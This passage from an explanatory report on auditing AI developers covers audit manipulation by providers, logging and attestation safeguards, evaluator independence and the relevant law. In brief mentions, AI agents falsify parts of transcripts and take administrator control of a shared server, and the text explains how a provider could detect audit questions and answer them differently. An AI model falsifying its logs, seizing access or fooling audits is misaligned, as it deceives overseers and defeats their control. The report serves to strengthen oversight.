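The auditor can plant questions whose real answers they already know, perhaps from using the public service as a customer. If the provider can't recognise these questions, the earlier formula gives the chance of detecting at least one changed answer. When two of 400 answers have been changed, that chance is only 22% with 50 planted questions.

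Under another form of manipulation, the provider answers truthfully during the audit and changes the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model has to repeat its old answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again. They then calculate how far the gap between the two groups could move. For a model flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the largest possible difference is

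2 − (a + b),

where a and b are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. The gap itself runs from −1 to 1, so 2 means that the audit places no limit on it.

For example, if each group has 1,000 people and the auditor asks about 100 from each, the result is 1.8. The provider keeps its 200 old answers but can approve all 900 remaining people in one group and none in the other, or the reverse. Choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't help, because the formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about. Godinot and colleagues therefore conclude that no strategy can beat random sampling here. Simple models left much less room for manipulation on the larger datasets the researchers tried, because a simple model can't change its other answers freely while keeping the old ones.

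This result is a worst case and doesn't show that providers behave this way. The auditor can also defend against it by returning with new questions. But large language models are flexible enough for the result to be a concern, and a developer doesn't need to retrain one, since a small program in front of the model could recognise the old questions.

Auditors may hope to detect manipulation by spotting answers that an honest model would be unlikely to give, judging for instance from a set of cases with known outcomes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails if the provider knows what the auditor expects and at least one set of answers would look both honest and fair, because the provider can give those answers. Auditors therefore have to keep their reference cases private, and a public benchmark is a poor check on a provider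 who wants to cheat.

The 2026 protocol also hides which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of cases. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a short code that commits it to these answers without revealing them. The auditor then retrieves a sample using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which returns encrypted entries from the list without showing the provider which ones they are, so the provider can no longer correct only the cases in the sample.

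In tests on criminal reoffending data, a provider hiding half of a racial disparity had to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that it would have to change 156 of 2,778 under the new protocol. With 50 planted questions, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech dataset with few cases in the smaller group, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

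These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In all seven published comparisons, the provider under the new protocol changes roughly enough answers to remove the entire disparity, to guard against an unlucky sample. A provider willing to accept about even odds of failing could remove half the disparity, as before. It would then change about the same proportion of answers as in an ordinary audit, and planted questions would catch it about as often. The protocol's main benefit in that case is that the provider can't be sure of passing.

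The provider also knows the whole list, so it could answer the list with a fairer system than its customers get. The auditor can detect this by planting questions whose answers it has already obtained from the ordinary service. For yes-or-no decisions, it can compare the answers one by one. For a chat model, it can send the same prompts through the audit connection and a customer account, then apply the statistical tests described above. A mismatch would at least show that the two connections differ. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on substituted answers had no second connection for comparison.

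### Are the logs complete and unaltered?

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor of such agents needs at least one record that the agents can't write to, and preferably one that the audited team can't change either.

The simplest arrangement is to capture logs separately. The machine that carries out an agent's commands, or the gateway that passes its network traffic, sends a copy of each event to a system under someone else's control. If a transcript says the agent read a local file but the gateway recorded a connection to an outside server, the auditor knows something is wrong with one of the two records. Nuclear inspectors use their own cameras and seals for similar reasons. The copy is useful only if the agents have no access rights to the collecting system. The auditor should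 test this, since OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of a shared server.

A hash protects a record from later changes. It is a short code, often 64 characters long, that a program calculates from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file that has the same one. For a log, each new hash can include the previous one:

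new hash = H(previous hash, new entry).

The latest hash then depends on every entry so far. Suppose a developer sends it to the auditor every hour, and at noon somebody deletes an entry made at 10.15. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the result no longer matches the hash from 11 o'clock. The auditor learns that the log has changed, but can't recover the lost entry from the hash. The auditor wouldn't detect a deletion made at 10.40, before the 11 o'clock hash was sent, or an event that somebody had kept out of the log.

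Hashes are one of the easier things for an auditor to request, because the developer can send them without revealing the contents. The developer can also hash model weights and test plans. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that plans matter because a developer may produce many acceptable models and present the one that makes the best impression. The developer doesn't have to misreport anything about the chosen model, and an auditor who repeats the training with the same code and data will get the same result. The paper suggests combining audits of code and data with pre-registration, in which the developer commits to a plan beforehand. A hash can prove that the plan existed on a given date, but the developer could already have tried 50 models before writing it.

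A hash of the weights proves which file the developer committed to, but not that the developer uses that file to serve customers. Some secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, address this through hardware attestation. They measure the software and model loaded into them and sign the result with a key stored in the chip. An auditor can check the signature and compare the measurement with the tested model's.

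Attestation slows a model only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output by about 3%, from 971 tokens a second to 943, and raised the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. A developer would still have to install the system and let outsiders examine enough of the software to know what the measurement means. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

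A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that an answer came from the weights it committed to, without revealing them. The proof is a file that anyone can check. Researchers have also built proofs about fairness in training and use, but mostly for much simpler models. These proofs take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial.

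| Method | What it proves | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate log capture | Which events passed the point of capture | Whoever runs the collecting system; that nothing took another route |
| Hashes sent in advance | That a record hasn't changed since a given time | That the record was true and complete when the developer hashed it |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and model a particular machine loaded | The chip's maker, the security of the chip, and that requests really go to that machine |
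| Cryptographic proof | That an output follows from the committed model and the stated input | That the input was genuine and that the developer uses the same model elsewhere |

### Can an audit do without trust in the company?

Suppose a developer adopted all of these methods except cryptographic proofs, which are too slow. An auditor could then establish which model had answered a request to the public service and whether anyone had later changed the log. This would be a large improvement on current audits, which mostly rely on the developer's word for both.

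But the auditor would know nothing about a machine that the developer had left out of the system. Attestation can show that 10,000 chips are running the tested model, but the developer's staff may be using a different model on 5,000 others. Finding those chips requires the completeness checks described in the previous section, which can miss small runs. An agent may also act in ways that no sensor records. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest assurance level for audits that can rule out material deception by the company, and want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research that would make such audits possible. Until then, auditors can reduce the number of statements they have to take on trust, but not to zero.

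Most technical methods also need the developer's help. An outside auditor can't install a collector on a company's network or turn on attestation. Auditors can statistically compare public services without permission, but this is the weakest method against a provider who cheats selectively.

Auditors could make much more use of ordinary confirmation requests. Wirecard's bank was a separate company with its own records, whereas an AI developer often keeps the only full record of what its models did. But other companies hold parts of that record. A cloud company knows how many chips the developer rented and when, an outside testing firm knows which tests it set up, and a software host may have logs of the agents' downloads. The developer would normally have to permit these companies to answer, just as a bank needs its customer's permission. The auditor would write the questions and receive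 the replies directly. If a developer refused, the auditor could follow ISA 505 by asking for the reason and looking for the same facts elsewhere, and should state in the audit report which company it could not ask.

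## Who appoints, pays and can restrict the auditor

An auditor with sound evidence of a failure may still not report it, either for fear of losing the client or because the contract lets the developer delete the finding. Both lower the probability of reporting, the last of the three factors of detection power, however good the auditor's access is.

Who appoints and pays an auditor can also affect what the auditor finds, because an auditor who doesn't expect to report a failure has little reason to look for it. The best evidence on this comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

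### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses the auditor or controls the fee.

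The existing system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

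The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

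Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules. The first two rows below are for particles in chimney smoke. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

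Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of factories as meeting the particle limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also missed some very clean factories, perhaps because writing down a number just below the limit took less effort than measuring.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories where the researchers had appointed and paid them than at those under the old rules. So even if better auditors chose to work under the new rules, that doesn't explain the result.

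The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's record of punishment, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories therefore cut pollution mainly where a truthful report was likely to have serious consequences.

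Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

A rough calculation shows why the changes would work better together. Suppose an honest report requires measurements that cost m, and carries a probability r of losing a client worth V. A false report has a probability b of exposure, at a loss of L to the auditor. Honesty pays when

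b × L ≥ m + r × V.

Random assignment reduces r, the risk of dismissal by the factory, to zero. The study put the added cost of doing the work properly at about 26,000 rupees. If b, the chance that repeat measurements expose a false report, is 0.2, then L, the auditor's loss when caught, has to be at least 130,000 rupees, or about three fees, to offset that cost. A firm that audits several factories in the scheme could lose that much by losing its place. Without repeat measurements, b is close to zero, and a higher fee alone gives the auditor no financial reason to measure anything.

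The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate extra costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules in response.

### Repeat visits and experience

Auditors can also become less effective without any financial motive. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They come from one large auditing firm, whose clients wanted to know whether suppliers were following their codes of conduct. Auditors recorded fewer violations when

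- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- someone on the team had audited that supplier before
- the team had less experience or less training
- the team consisted only of men.

The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, but the evidence is weaker. These auditors were not assigned at random, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may, for example, differ from those that don't. The study also counts the violations that auditors recorded rather than those that existed.

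Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why returning auditors record fewer violations. They tend to look again at the areas they concentrated on before, and they may come to see things as the managers do. This is a reason to regularly replace some members of a team embedded at an AI developer. But replacing the whole team would lose the experience that the same study associates with recording more violations, and an auditor who has spent six months learning a developer's systems is hard to replace. It may be better to add one or two newcomers at a time and have them examine some records before they hear the team's conclusions.

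### What employees notice

Employees are in position all year and don't need permission to see their own work. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips revealed 43% of the 2,402 cases. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips revealed nearly a quarter of the cases. Internal audit was the first to detect 15% of the cases.

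External auditors were the first to detect the fraud in no more than 3% of cases, although 83% of the organisations had an outside firm auditing their accounts. The frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for those uncovered by tips.

The 43% is the share of detected frauds that came to light through tips. If 1,000 frauds take place and 100 are detected, 43 of them through tips, then tips have uncovered 4.3% of all the frauds. The survey can't show what share of all frauds tips uncover, because nobody knows how many remain hidden.

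The sample also favours methods used inside companies, because about 59% of respondents were in-house examiners and only 2% were external auditors. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the investigation had to be complete and have identified a likely culprit. The median loss was $104,000, which a large company's auditor might reasonably consider too small to affect the accounts, and an audit of the accounts is not designed to find every theft. Still, tips uncovered so many more cases than external audits did that an auditor who plans to examine only documents should reconsider.

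Staff at AI developers are likely to see things that no outsider would know to ask about, such as an unexplained gap in a log or a test that someone stopped early. An employee who tells an evaluator about one of these may also reveal confidential information, and the company's rules may treat telling an evaluator the same as telling a competitor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety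 as a result.

OpenAI disputed this description. It said that it was committed to bringing in external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts could be describing the same conversations, because an employee can break a policy on confidential information by talking to an evaluator. Without seeing the messages and the policy, an outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if OpenAI was within its rights, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because an employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably say nothing.

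An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty before starting work by asking the developer to tell all staff in writing which evaluators they may speak to, what they may show them, and that nobody will punish staff for doing so in good faith. A rule that staff may talk freely to the named evaluators is much easier to follow than one that requires staff to decide what counts as sensitive. The terms OpenAI gave Apollo in November are clear, but they protect only the employees on an approved list.

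An evaluator can also measure how well a channel works. If 2,000 employees could use it and nobody has done so in six months, either the company has had no problems worth reporting or the staff don't trust the channel. A short anonymous survey asking staff whether they would use it could help the evaluator tell which.

### Silent exits and redactions

METR has explained in unusual detail how the companies' terms affected its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. The companies had no right to approve publication, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

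But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave at any point without readers learning that METR had been assessing it. A company has most reason to leave when the findings are bad, so this option can make the published results look better than the full results. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten companies, three of which have a serious problem, and two of those three leave quietly. The published report would then show a serious problem at one of eight companies, or 12.5%, when the rate among all ten was 30%.

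The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments.

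Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary good practice. Demanding stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones is more worrying, because it would bias a report even if every sentence in it were true. METR has criticised a developer in public, as it did in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, but readers can't count the criticisms that it decided not to publish.

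### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that as late as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one of its sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

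The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators would take what they learned to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams work, and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. Their concern about leaks is reasonable. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

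Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

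The right to redact a report can be nearly as powerful as the right to approve it, depending on how the contract defines confidential information. A developer may regard the amount of computing power behind a model as a trade secret, while an evaluator needs that figure to explain how fast the models are improving. If "confidential" means everything the developer hasn't published, the developer can remove any finding based on access to unpublished information. A contract can avoid this by listing the kinds of information the developer may remove, such as passwords or details of a model's design, and stating that the developer may not remove the fact that an incident happened.

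On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, as CNA reported. Under those terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

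| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit the summary | Approve the final text |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymise; leave silently | Publish without approval; note important redactions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Refuse approval | Publish if Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's middle and highest tiers | Require redactions | Publish without approval; challenge redactions publicly |
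| OpenAI's description of its practice | Redact confidential information | Disclose whether there were major redactions |

The lowest tier creates an incentive problem similar to the one in Gujarat. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after its current review. Testing a new partner first is reasonable, but SecureBio may believe a harsh review would hurt its chances. Anthropic could largely remove that suspicion by stating in advance what a partner must do to move up a tier, and by disregarding the review's conclusions when it decides.

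Public challenges to redactions are useful, but readers can't tell which side is right. An opinion from a third party who has read the full text would help. METR (2026) played a similar role in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it received the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's deletions against four criteria. Someone with no stake in the dispute could do the same for an evaluator's own report.

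### Who pays the evaluators

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict. It states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free usage. CNBC reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Because METR charges no fee, a developer can't threaten to withhold one, but it can decline to invite METR back.

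Access matters to METR much as repeat business mattered to the auditors in Gujarat, so V in the formula above can be the value of access rather than money. For an organisation whose purpose is to study the most advanced models, losing access to them could be worse than losing a client. Central funding would not solve this problem as long as each developer could still choose who gets access.

The consulting firm Accenture has both kinds of conflict. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An unfavourable safety report could therefore harm a business that Accenture shares with the company it is examining.

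In September, evaluators published an open letter opposing such arrangements. Its signatories, more than 200 researchers, argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, and ask for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent and there is no settled funding system, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

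A large commercial firm has some advantages. Accenture can supply many more people than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Accenture is also large enough that losing one contract would not threaten its survival. However, the people who write the report may still depend on that contract. Accenture could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the joint business, and it could publish how much it earns from Anthropic in total.

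### What the law gives an auditor

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A law can change that by letting someone other than the developer appoint the auditor or by requiring access.

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents aren't enough to check compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers have applied since August 2026.

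The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, and it excludes research and testing before that point. The Commission can appoint its own experts to examine a released model, but its powers probably would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the developer's most serious incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents to the state. An outside auditor can compare a developer's conduct with what it has published, but usually needs permission to see the records that would show whether the two match.

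California has focused on who may act as an auditor. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CNBC, one sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed these organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps in this direction.

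The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, would use such organisations nationally. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports its use of these organisations. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

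He is right about the danger, but licensing alone may not prevent it. Every auditor in the Gujarat experiment had a certificate that the government issued and could revoke, yet under the old rules they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone repeated their measurements. A licensing law that lets a developer pick any licensed organisation and negotiate its fee would leave the developer in the same position as the factories under the old rules.

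The White House accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September is one page long and voluntary. It encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't explain how reviews should be conducted. A company could satisfy it by hiring a firm of its choice to examine one product, without including its internal agents or publishing the result.

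### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI developers

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, but random assignment is still possible with small numbers. Suppose five evaluators qualify and four developers need one. A public body could draw an evaluator for each developer by lot, excluding any with commercial ties, and pay the evaluators from a fund that all four developers contribute to. Developers could not choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who wrote a harsh report would still be in the next draw.

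Assignments would have to last longer than in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, where the auditor needs time to learn the client's business. Two or three years might be enough for an evaluator to become useful without growing too close to the staff. Developers would worry more about leaks if evaluators moved between competitors, so the rules might need a waiting period, which would leave fewer evaluators available for each draw.

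Repeat measurements are easier to introduce because they don't require a new system of appointments. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's work, for example by rerunning a test on the same model version or rereading a sample of transcripts. The first evaluator would know that their work might be checked, but not which parts. Two careful people can disagree about a transcript, so the body running the scheme would have to look for consistent differences rather than punish every mismatch.

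A public register could make it harder for a developer to end an audit unnoticed. The evaluator would record the developer's name and the audit's scope and start date before seeing any results. If no report appeared by the agreed date, anyone could ask why. The developer could still end the audit or insist on redactions, but readers would know that the audit had begun.
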